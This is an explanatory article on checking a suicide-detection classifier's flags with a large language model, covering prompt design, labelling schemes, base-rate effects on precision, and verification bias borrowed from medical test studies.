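# Using a large language model to check the flags of a suicide-detection classifier

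## What happens when one model checks another model's suicide flags?

Suicide-detection classifiers are programs that mark text suggesting suicidal thoughts. Chatbot companies run them on live conversations, and researchers run them on forum posts, phone messages and crisis-line transcripts. A positive label is called a flag. Many flags are wrong, so operators increasingly ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read the same text and judge whether the flag is right. A language model used this way is called a verifier.

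The classifier is usually much smaller than the language model that checks its flags. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs one on Claude.ai conversations, where a flag brings up a banner with helplines. Meta offers developers a safety model, Llama Guard, that has a separate category for suicide and self-harm. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared what six AI developers had made public by February 2026. Five had some policy on suicidal language, but fewer clearly explained how they detect it.

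### From message to flag

In an invented example, a student types to a chatbot late one evening, "Can't do this anymore. I want to go to sleep and not wake up until exams are over."

The classifier splits the message into tokens (words and pieces of words), turns them into numbers and passes them through a neural network trained on thousands of texts labeled suicidal or not. The network gives each text *x* a score *s* = *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags the text when *s* ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is the threshold. If the student's message scores 0.81 and the threshold is 0.5, the classifier flags it.

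The score measures how closely the message resembles the positive examples from training. Those examples often mention wanting to sleep and not wake up, and a small network may give too little weight to the message's last four words, which change its meaning. The operator chooses the threshold. At 0.9, the classifier would not flag this message, but it would also miss some messages from people in real danger.

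A flag's meaning depends on what the operator built the classifier to find. Anthropic designed its classifier to flag fiction with strong themes of suicide and users who want advice on helping someone else, because a helpline banner may be useful in those cases too. A verifier that checks only for suicidal thoughts in the user would mark those flags as false positives.

### The second reading

The verifier receives a prompt consisting of written instructions followed by the text. A full prompt includes a definition of suicidal content, some correctly labeled examples, any context the operator wants to include, and the required answer format. For the student's message, the definition might be "the writer expresses a wish to be dead or thoughts of ending their own life", and the required answer might be one word and a short reason.

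Small choices in the prompt matter a good deal. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts used for two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. One tells the model to act as a conservative mental health professional who defaults to "non-suicide". It lists direct and indirect signs, gives sample sentences for both labels and asks for only the label. But one of its samples of suicidal text is "School is overwhelming me, I can't cope anymore", which mentions neither death nor self-harm. A verifier given that sample could easily uphold the flag on the exam message.

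Another of their prompts asks the model to fill in six fields: suicidal intent, level of distress, any plan, any farewell, whether the language is metaphor or exaggeration, and a brief rationale. Its worked example is a student exaggerating about homework, with intent marked false. With this prompt, the same model might well reject the flag. We couldn't learn much about the student from either answer without knowing which prompt produced it.

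Context can also reverse the verdict. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something else after earlier signs of distress, including signs from a separate conversation. ChatGPT now carries some of that information forward in short factual notes, which a model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. Suppose the student had written an hour earlier that nobody would notice if they were gone. A verifier that sees only the exam message cannot take this into account, so one that sees all of the evening's messages may disagree with the classifier simply because it had more to read.

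Suppose the verifier sees one message and answers "not suicidal: exaggeration about exams". Scoring whether that answer is right requires a reference standard, which is a judgement that the scorer treats as correct. This judgement usually comes from trained human raters.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Once there is a reference standard, every text falls into one of four cells. Together they make up a confusion matrix. Here is one for 1,000 invented texts:

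| | Suicidal content | No suicidal content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 true positives | 40 false positives | 80 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 false negatives | 910 true negatives | 920 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all texts that are truly positive (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly positive texts that the classifier flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of truly negative texts that it does not flag (910 of 950, or 95.8%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (40 of 80, or 50%). If the human raters agree with the verifier about the exam message, that message is one of the 40 false positives.

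Sensitivity is measured only on the truly positive texts and specificity only on the truly negative ones, so neither has to change when suicidal content becomes rarer. Precision is calculated from both groups, and it falls as the base rate falls, even if the classifier works exactly as before.

On a large chatbot, the base rate is far below 5%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's 2026 posts on the subject did not update either number. One of them, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the 0.15% still held, that would be about 1.35 million people every week.

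In a million messages at OpenAI's rate, some 500 are truly positive, and the classifier from the table catches 400 of them. It also wrongly flags 4.2% of the other 999,500, or about 42,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. To return to a precision of 50%, the classifier would need a specificity of 99.96%. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

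The prevalence estimates come from a detection system, and OpenAI published neither its sensitivity nor its precision. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot and that the estimates may change significantly. They are good enough to show that suicidal content makes up a small share of messages but involves many people, though I would not rely on them to the second decimal place.

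### Three uses for the verdict

The verifier has labeled the exam message as not suicidal. The effect of that label depends on where the operator has put the verifier. People often confuse the possible arrangements because they all produce a set of texts with two labels each.

**A live second stage** checks each flag before the system acts on it. If the verifier rejects the flag on the exam message, the student never sees the banner. Suppose that, of the 80 flags in the table, the verifier cancels 30 of the false ones and 4 of the true ones. Of the remaining 46 flags, 36 are correct, so precision rises from 50% to 78%, but sensitivity drops from 80% to 72%. A second stage that can only cancel flags cannot raise sensitivity, because the ten texts the classifier missed never reach it.

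Song and colleagues built a second stage that can add flags as well as cancel them, because it also reviews uncertain posts that their classifier alone would have passed. The classifier is BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they trained further on Reddit posts. When a post is short and BERT's score is decisive, BERT's label stands. Long or uncertain posts go to three language-model voters, one with an ultra-sensitive prompt, one with the conservative prompt and one with a balanced "expert" prompt. The votes count equally, and BERT breaks ties. BERT's label stood without a vote for 15,681 of the 23,200 Reddit test posts (67.6%).

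The paper reports its results mainly as F1, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* as 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*). On the Reddit posts that reached the second stage, the language-model vote scored 96.6%, slightly lower than the 97.2% for BERT alone. The large gain came on 1,605 posts that express suicidal thoughts only indirectly, where F1 rose from 94.7% to 99.97%. But a language model wrote those posts, and all of them are positive, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. BERT was also at a disadvantage there because it read at most 256 tokens of each post, and the average post had about 420.

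The Reddit figures also call for caution. Song and colleagues counted a post as suicidal if it came from r/SuicideWatch, a support forum, and as non-suicidal if it came from r/teenagers, with half the posts in each group. The share of suicidal posts is therefore a thousand times OpenAI's rate for messages, so precision measured on this set will not carry over to a chatbot.

I think the effect of the prompt does carry over. GPT-5 found 85% of the suicidal Reddit posts with the expert prompt and 99.98% with the ultra-sensitive prompt. But precision with the ultra-sensitive prompt works out to about 55%, and flagging every post would have given 50%. On the indirect posts, the same change of prompt raised GPT-5's sensitivity from 52% to 99%. A description of a check is therefore incomplete if it names the model but not the prompt.

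**A retrospective check** is a post hoc check (any check made after the classifier has labelled the text) that happens after the action. The operator or a research team has the verifier re-read stored texts that the classifier flagged. An audit of 20,000 conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash used stored data of this kind. The check changes nothing for the student, because the banner appeared weeks ago. The operator or research team uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the classifier's flags, whether its threshold is too low, and how many of last month's flags to report as real. In the table, this check covers the 80 texts in the top row.

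In **an independent relabelling**, the verifier labels a sample of all the texts, flagged and unflagged, without knowing how the classifier labelled them. The exam message is included only if it happens to be sampled. Only this arrangement covers all four cells of the confusion matrix, so it is the one to use when deciding whether the classifier misses too much to be put into service or kept there. Its drawback is that truly positive texts are rare. At OpenAI's rate, a simple random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five, which is too few to estimate sensitivity well.

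An operator can use the same model and prompt in all three places. A sentence such as "a language model confirmed 90% of the flags" could equally describe either of the first two, and readers can easily mistake it for a result of the third.

### Volume, cost and strain

A language model is useful for this job because there can be too many flags for people to read. The million messages above produced roughly 42,500 flags. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators often have to decide in 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. At that speed, reading the flags would take between 118 and 354 hours, and very few of them would be correct. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

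*Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* reports that repeated exposure to distressing posts can desensitise moderators. It recommends regular breaks and firm limits on hours, especially in forums about suicide and self-harm. Desensitisation harms the people reading the posts and also makes their judgements less reliable as a reference standard.

A language model costs much less than a trained reader but much more than a small classifier, so Song and colleagues run BERT first. They say this cuts the cost of the language model significantly but give no dollar figure. The saving depends on the comparison. Three votes on each of the 7,519 posts that reached the second stage take 22,557 model calls, which is about a third of what three votes on every post would take, but nearly as many as a single language model would need to read all 23,200 posts once.

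Some operators still want a person to make the final check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. An automated system raises the flag, and ChatGPT tells the user that an alert may follow. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, with a target of under an hour, and no alert goes out unless they agree that the concern is serious. Sending a needless alert to the mother of the student with the exams would be a more serious mistake than showing the student a needless helpline banner, which would only be a brief irritation.

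## What would make a suicide label correct?

If the verifier upholds a flag and a human rater agrees, the operator will probably record the label as confirmed. But "confirmed" can mean four different things: that the text mentions suicide, that the writer is talking about their own current thoughts, that the writer means what they say, or that the writer is in danger. Some of these can be true while others are false, even in ordinary messages such as the invented ones below.

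| Text | Mentions suicide | Own current thoughts | Writer means it | Writer is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If this printer jams again I'm going to kill myself lol" | Yes | Yes, read literally | Almost certainly not | Unknown |
| "'Tonight I'm going to end my life.' Had this song on repeat all week" | Yes | No, the words are the singer's | Unclear | Unknown |
| "My roommate says she wants to kill herself and I don't know what to do" | Yes | No | The worry is sincere | Unknown, and the roommate may be |
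| "I tried to end my life at nineteen. I'm thirty now and so glad I'm here" | Yes | No | Meant it then | Unknown, though a past attempt raises the odds |
| "I think about killing myself most nights now" | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unknown, though such thoughts raise the odds |

If the reference standard is a mention of suicide, a classifier that flags all five has a precision of 100%. Precision falls to 40% if the words, read literally, must describe the writer's own current thoughts, and to 20% if the writer must also mean them (unless the song turns out to be a disclosure). The student who wanted to sleep until exams were over never mentioned suicide. The verifier's answer, "exaggeration about exams", concerns whether the student meant it.

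Published labeling schemes differ in the same way, sometimes under the same names. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) point out that researchers use "suicide content detection" both for grading how harmful a text is and for grading the risk to its author. Their scheme grades the author's risk on four levels: Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. In *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk (2024) used a Reddit benchmark for a competition, and its four levels have the same names.

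The benchmark labels the sentence "I'm a burden to everyone and it will never get better" an Indicator, its lowest level, because it contains no explicit expression about suicide. Krishnan and colleagues' scheme labels it Ideation, because hopelessness and feeling like a burden are enough for that level. Both schemes label the worried roommate's message Indicator and, at least on a literal reading, the thirty-year-old's message Attempt, which Krishnan and colleagues treat as a psychiatric emergency.

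### From interview to rating sheet

Many of these schemes descend from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a list of questions that an interviewer puts to a person, such as whether they have had any thoughts about killing themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration considers it the gold standard for assessing suicide risk in clinical trials, according to *Reading Between the Signs* (2025). A study of Nairobi residents, *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, sets out its structure. Severity of ideation has five levels:

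1. a wish to be dead
2. non-specific thoughts of suicide
3. thoughts that include a method
4. intent
5. intent with a plan

Other parts of the scale cover how frequent, lasting and controllable the thoughts are, what deters the person, what the person has done, and how much physical harm any attempt caused.

An interviewer who is unsure can ask another question, but someone rating a stored post can't. If the post doesn't mention a plan, the rater can't find out whether the writer has one. For *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), psychologists and two trained Columbia assessors scored 1,200 posts from r/SuicideWatch from 0 to 6. Some of the scale's distinctions also change when researchers adapt it. The Columbia scale treats a plan as the highest level of ideation, while the paper's benchmark classifies it as Behavior.

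A coding manual is meant to make up for the missing interview by listing what counts as evidence. In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018), four experts rated 245 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch as at no, low, moderate or severe risk. Two experts received only short definitions and relied on their training. The other two received a manual covering thoughts, feelings, logistics (such as access to means) and context (such as earlier attempts or isolation). The pair with the manual agreed more closely, scoring 0.84 against 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With only two experts in each pair, the difference could be due to the experts rather than the manual.

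Untrained raters did not reach the same standard with the manual. Crowdworkers who used it reached only 0.55, and they rated 51 of the 115 moderate-risk users as severe. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) reports 0.56 on a similar measure for its own team of one computer-science lecturer and four undergraduates. When a paper reports "human-labeled data", the raters could be trained or untrained.

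Under the manual's rules, raters could never lower a rating, so if someone wrote that they were going to kill themselves and later wrote that they had decided not to, the earlier post set the label. That is a cautious rule for a safety tool, but the label no longer describes the person's current thoughts. If these labels were used to score a verifier that read only the later post, an accurate answer of "not suicidal" would be marked wrong.

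Expert labels often come from fewer experts than the word "panel" suggests. One psychiatrist labeled all 516 posts for Krishnan and colleagues. Two others relabeled 20 of them and never differed from him by more than one level, but only he rated the other 496. He also wrote both the rubric and the language models' prompt before he labeled anything. A model's score with that prompt therefore partly measures how well it follows one clinician's definitions.

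When several raters label every text, someone has to combine their answers. If three of five raters call the exam message suicidal, a majority vote records a positive, just as it would if all five had agreed. A verifier that answers "not suicidal" is then counted as wrong, although two raters gave the same answer. Shing and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability and weights their answers by it. This handles careless raters better than a majority vote does, but it still produces a single label for a text on which careful people disagree.

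### Labels that nobody made by reading

Rating is slow, so many researchers replace it with a proxy that is easier to collect, such as the forum labels that Song and colleagues used. But r/SuicideWatch also welcomes people who are worried about someone else. In the study by Shing and colleagues, experts saw no evidence of risk in 36 of the 245 posters (15%). The psychiatrist in the 2026 study put 127 of 516 posts (25%) in Indicator, the level for posts with no clear sign of personal risk. That share can't be applied to the whole forum, because the collectors deliberately looked for posts at under-represented levels. Still, if forum labels were the reference standard, a verifier that correctly rejected such posts would score worse than one that upheld every flag.

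The best test of proxy labels comes from work on schizophrenia. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) compares four models trained to recognize people with the condition from their posts. Three of the models each used a different proxy group as positive examples: Twitter followers of a schizophrenia support organization, people who had tweeted that they had the diagnosis, and people whose tweets about a diagnosis had convinced two psychiatrists. The fourth learned from patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. The researchers tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy volunteers.

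They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Source of the training labels | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on diagnosed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Self-report checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 |
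| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model with the best score on its own data did worst on patients. It identified only 2 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 9 healthy volunteers. It had learned to detect people who talk about mental illness, because phrases such as "mental health", "help" and "illness" counted heavily towards a positive answer. The followers of a support account are likely to include carers and professionals who use those words.

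The numbers are rough because the test covered only 29 people. The proxy data also came from Twitter, while 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook, so some of the fall may be due to the change of platform rather than the labels. But the ranking makes sense, and a forum label for suicidal thoughts is open to the same objection, because a classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers can score well by recognizing a support forum.

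Another option is to ask the people who wrote the posts. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts*, matched 83,292 posts by 1,002 Facebook users with questionnaires the users had filled in. A questionnaire gives evidence about the person that does not depend on anyone's reading of the posts. However, it cannot settle whether a particular post expresses suicidal thoughts, because someone who has them may also post about unrelated things.

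### Hospital notes and death records

Clinical records seem to be a more reliable basis for labels, because a professional has met the patient, but annotators can still disagree about how to label them. *ScAN* (Rawat, Kovaly and colleagues, 2022), a widely available dataset, contains 12,759 notes from a Boston hospital labeled for suicide attempts and suicidal ideation. One trained annotator labeled the notes, and a senior physician independently labeled 330 of them. The two agreed on every hospital stay but on only 85% of sentences. The dataset defines ideation broadly, as any sign of wanting to take one's own life or to harm oneself, so a wish to self-injure without dying can count.

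In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) used software to search the labeled passages for words marking negation, history or uncertainty. Of 897 passages labeled as showing suicidal ideation, 27.8% contained historical markers. Some of these patients may have had suicidal thoughts in the past but none during the stay. Garg and colleagues predict that a classifier trained on such labels would over-flag old episodes, but they did not train one to test this.

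Garg and colleagues' other main criticism concerns doubtful cases. The ScAN annotator marked 2,738 passages as "unsure", because the notes did not establish whether an injury was a suicide attempt, and only 170 as negative. Rawat and colleagues merged the two groups to train their model, reasoning that both kinds of patient usually go home. As a result, the notes left the question open in 94% of the merged passages. A verifier that answered "possible attempt" on one of these would be reading the notes fairly but would still be marked wrong. Garg and colleagues argue that the ScAN labels record what clinicians documented, under particular rules, and that users should read them that way, but they do not say the labels are mistaken.

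Official records also contain plain errors. In *A natural language processing approach to detect inconsistencies in death investigation notes*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues examined 267,804 US suicide deaths from 2003 to 2020. The labels they studied cover the circumstances, such as whether a family, mental health or physical health crisis came shortly before the death, not whether the death was a suicide. Coders follow a national manual, but a second person checks only 5% of the records. The paper gives an example of two notes that each describe an argument with a parent the night before the death, but only one has the family crisis label.

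To find more cases, the researchers trained a small language model on part of the data, had it predict the labels on the rest, and repeated this five times with different splits. They treated a label as suspect if the model contradicted it every time. In Ohio, they found 159 suspect labels for family crises. Two trained annotators reread those notes and confirmed 89 errors, of which 87 were crises that the original coder had missed. Because they reread only the suspect records, this does not give an error rate for the whole database. It does show that a person should reread the record when a model contradicts an official label, since the model was right in 56% of these cases and only rereading could identify which ones.

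### Why text cannot confirm danger

Better raters and cleaner records can improve labels for what a text mentions, whose thoughts it describes and whether the writer seems to mean them. They may not improve labels for danger, which concerns what may happen next. Even when a person describes their thoughts honestly and a rater reads them correctly, neither may be able to predict the outcome.

Franklin and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), combined 365 studies that followed people over time. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved in 50 years. Few of the studies combined several risk factors, so the researchers called for machine learning to combine them.

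Later research has not shown that algorithms can predict suicide reliably. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies and concluded that the algorithms did no better than traditional risk scales. Specificity was high, at 91% to 95%, but sensitivity was 45% to 82%, and only 6% to 17% of the people whom an algorithm marked as high risk later had the predicted outcome.

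The arithmetic is that of any rare event. A positive result multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Spittal and colleagues give an example using a ratio of 10, which is slightly better than their pooled results. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year. A positive result raises a person's risk to about 0.1%, so about 999 of every 1,000 people with a positive result would not die by suicide that year.

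Most of these studies used health records, so they are only indirect evidence about messages, which can contain things that records lack, such as a plan for tonight. But clinicians who have met the patient also predict poorly, even though they usually have much more information than a verifier. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians had judged 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves not to be at risk. About 80% of the patients they judged to be at high risk did not harm themselves.

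Teismann and colleagues give several reasons that apply directly to text. Roughly 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior do not tell anyone. Suicidal thoughts can change in intensity very quickly, so an accurate reading may soon be out of date. In the studies they cite, 11% to 17% of people reported having no suicidal thoughts or plan before their attempt. If so, they would have had nothing to write down.

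In one study, more than 80,000 people answered a questionnaire about recent thoughts of being dead or harming themselves. Over four years, about 10 in 3,000 of those who had such thoughts nearly every day died by suicide, compared with 1 in 3,000 of those who had none. The label "suicidal thoughts" could be correct for everyone in the first group, even though about 99.7% of them did not die by suicide during that time.

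Suicide is even harder to predict over a short period. For patients just discharged from psychiatric hospitals, Teismann and colleagues modeled about 77 false alarms per correct prediction of suicide over a year, and about 660 over a week. Chatbot operators mostly want to know whether a user is in danger that night. Waiting to see what happens would not show whether an individual label was correct either, because a person who is alive a year later may have been in real danger and received help.

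### When the decision is only whether to offer help

An operator can justify showing a helpline banner without predicting anyone's death. Showing it is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the share of flags that are correct, *B* is the benefit of a banner to a person with suicidal thoughts, and *C* is the nuisance of a needless one. With the 400 correct flags and roughly 42,000 wrong ones of the earlier example, the benefit would have to be more than about 105 times the nuisance. That is easy to believe, because someone who doesn't need the banner can close it in a second, while someone who does may use it to reach a counselor.

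Clinical thinking supports this reply. Shing and colleagues judged false positives preferable to false negatives when a flag leads only to a closer look. Teismann and colleagues describe a precautionary principle under which a serious and plausible threat justifies action even if nobody can quantify it. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm, not just those an algorithm ranks highest. A banner is also appropriate for the worried roommate, so misjudging whose thoughts the text describes may do no harm.

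The reply is weaker for an alert to a relative or a call to the police, where a 105-to-1 ratio is much harder to defend. It also doesn't justify withholding help after a negative verdict. English national guidelines on self-harm, which Teismann and colleagues cite, warn against using low, medium and high risk categories to decide who gets treatment, and patients in the low category often get very little treatment. If a verifier rejects the flag on the exam message, the operator has a reason to think the student was exaggerating, but no evidence that the student is safe.

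## What can be learned from re-reading only the flagged texts?

Suppose an operator has defined its label and has a verifier that applies the definition without error. In one month, the classifier processes 100,000 conversations and flags 1,790. The verifier re-reads the flagged conversations and confirms 800. Because the verifier makes no mistakes, the classifier's precision for that month is exactly 800/1,790, or about 44.7%.

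Sensitivity has a different denominator, the number of truly positive conversations, including those the classifier did not flag. The verifier did not check the 98,210 unflagged conversations, which could include 200 true cases or 2,000.

| | 200 missed cases | 2,000 missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,790 | 1,790 |
| Confirmed flags | 800 | 800 |
| **Precision** | **44.7%** | **44.7%** |
| All true cases | 1,000 | 2,800 |
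| Base rate | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| **Sensitivity** | **80%** | **28.6%** |
| Specificity | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The 1,790 flagged texts are the same in both columns, so neither a better verifier nor a second reading of the flags would help tell the columns apart. The check is compatible with any sensitivity from 0.8%, if every unflagged conversation is a true case, to 100%, if none is. The base rate in the left-hand column is at least realistic, since *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot Ash.

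Specificity barely differs between the columns. The verifier read all 990 wrong flags, and the number of truly negative conversations is close to 100,000 either way. An operator who assumes that suicidal content is rare can therefore estimate specificity well from the flags alone. No similar assumption gives sensitivity, because even a few hundred extra missed cases, a tiny part of the unflagged text, would be a large part of the true cases.

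The count of confirmed flags is more useful when two classifiers are run on the same conversations. If the first correctly flags 800 cases and the second 880, the second's sensitivity is 1.1 times the first's, however many cases both missed, because the unknown total number of true cases cancels out. Comparing counts can also reveal a bad trade of sensitivity for precision. If the operator raises the first classifier's threshold so that it flags 600 of the 100,000 conversations, 480 of them correctly, its precision rises to 80%. But it now finds 480 true cases instead of 800, so its sensitivity has fallen by 40% from its original value, even though that value is unknown.

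### Why precision can fall when the classifier has not changed

In the earlier example of a million messages, fewer than one flag in a hundred was correct because suicidal content was so rare. The general formula is:

precision = sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Here is the classifier from the left-hand column, with sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 99%, reading 100,000 conversations at four base rates.

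| Base rate | True cases | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 89.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 40 | about 1,000 | 3.8% |

As true cases become rarer, the number of correct flags falls, but the number of wrong ones stays near 1,000. When 0.05% of texts are true cases, which is OpenAI's rate for messages, a classifier that performed respectably on a test set with 10% positives produces 25 wrong flags for every correct one.

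The same arithmetic applies to screening for infections. In *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave the example of a chlamydia test with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the infection, 90.4% of positive results are correct, but if only 2% have it, the share of correct positives falls to 63.4%.

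A monthly check of flags is easy to misread because precision changes with the share of true cases. If true cases fell from 1% to 0.5% of conversations over the summer holidays, precision would drop from 44.7% to 28.7%. An engineer who mistook the drop for a fault might retrain a classifier that was working as before. A rise in precision could likewise mean either a better classifier or more users in distress.

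### Partial verification

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with not knowing how many cases a test misses. Doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose level of PSA, a protein in the blood, is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains, they therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes scans for the spread of oesophageal cancer, where a doctor can physically take a sample only from the spots that the scan lit up. By contrast, an operator with stored conversations can open an unflagged one as easily as a flagged one.

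Partial verification bias arises when researchers give the reference test mainly to people who tested positive and then calculate sensitivity and specificity from the people they checked. Begg and Greenes published the classic analysis in 1983. If researchers check only flagged texts, the calculation gives a sensitivity of 800/800, or 100%, and a specificity of 0%, which are obviously implausible. The error is harder to spot when they also check some unflagged texts.

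Suppose the perfect verifier also reads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, and 2,000 of the 98,210 unflagged conversations are true cases. The sample should contain about 20 of them. If the operator simply pools the sample with the flagged conversations, the pool has about 820 true cases, of which the classifier flagged 800. That gives a sensitivity of 97.6%, which is too high, since the real figure is 28.6%. The pooled specificity is too low, at about 50%, because the pool contains every wrong flag but only about 1% of the texts that the classifier correctly passed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two errors for medical tests.

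Begg and Greenes also supplied a correction, which in this simple case means scaling up the unflagged sample. Each of the 1,000 unflagged conversations represents about 98, so the 20 missed cases represent 1,964, and sensitivity is 800/2,764, or 28.9%. The method assumes that only the classifier's label determined which texts the verifier read. If the 1,000 conversations had come from user complaints, they would probably contain a higher proportion of true cases than the rest, and scaling them up would underestimate the classifier's sensitivity.

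The correction is also unreliable when the sample contains few missed cases, a problem noted in the title of the simulation study on verification bias. With 200 missed cases, a sample of 1,000 should contain about two. Estimated sensitivity would be 100% if the sample contained none, 89% if it contained one, and 73% if it contained three.

De Groot and colleagues note that this bias does not affect precision (the share of positive results that are correct) under the same assumption that only the test result decides who gets checked. If other information also plays a part, the estimate of precision is biased. An operator that re-reads all its flags, or a random sample of them, can therefore estimate precision without this bias. One that re-reads only the flags after which the user opened the helpline page will probably overestimate it.

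Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980. A later review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Checking the negatives with a simpler method can overstate how many of them are correct. De Groot and colleagues re-examined a study of a quick test for elbow fractures, which asks whether the patient can straighten the arm. Patients who failed were meant to have an X-ray, while those who passed were meant to get a follow-up phone call after 7 to 10 days. The original study treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who passed had X-rays against the protocol, which made it possible to correct the results. Judged by X-ray alone, the share of passes that were truly free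 of a fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

A suicide classifier's sensitivity could be overestimated in the same way if clinicians read the flagged texts and a language model read the unflagged ones. Any subtle disclosure that the language model missed would count as a correct negative.

### Sending only the disagreements to a third judge

Another shortcut is to have a language model label every conversation and pay a clinician to settle only the cases where its labels differ from the classifier's. The operator then scores the classifier against the settled labels. This seems sensible because a clinician's time is expensive, and microbiologists reasoned the same way.

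In the 1990s, laboratories had new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The usual reference standard was culture, which means growing the organism from a sample, but culture misses many infections. When a new test found an infection that culture had missed, the standard calculation counted the result as a false positive. Laboratories therefore used a procedure called discrepant analysis, in which they retested the samples on which the two methods disagreed, corrected the culture result where the retest contradicted it, and recalculated sensitivity and specificity.

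The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an invented example. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people and disagree on 9. A third test, which is always right, agrees with the new test on 8 of the 9. The laboratory changes the older test's results for those 8 to match the new test's, so they now count as agreements.

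| The new test's score | Against the older test | After settling the 9 disagreements | Against the truth for all 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The revised sensitivity is more than 11 points too high, even though the third test was perfect. The error comes from the 211 people on whom the first two tests agreed, because nobody rechecked them. Both tests missed 6 people who had the condition and flagged one who did not, and the revised table counts all 7 results as correct.

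The procedure can also only turn disagreements into agreements, never the reverse, so the overall score either rises or stays the same. The FDA points out that even replacing the third test with a coin flip would raise the score. With 9 disagreements, the coin would match the new test four or five times on average, lifting the score to about 98%.

Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, published in *The Lancet*, argued that the bias remains even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* defended the method by comparing it with the realistic alternative of continuing to rely on culture. The study found that the bias in specificity from discrepant analysis was small and generally less than the bias from culture, but that the sensitivity estimates were much less secure because they depended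 critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

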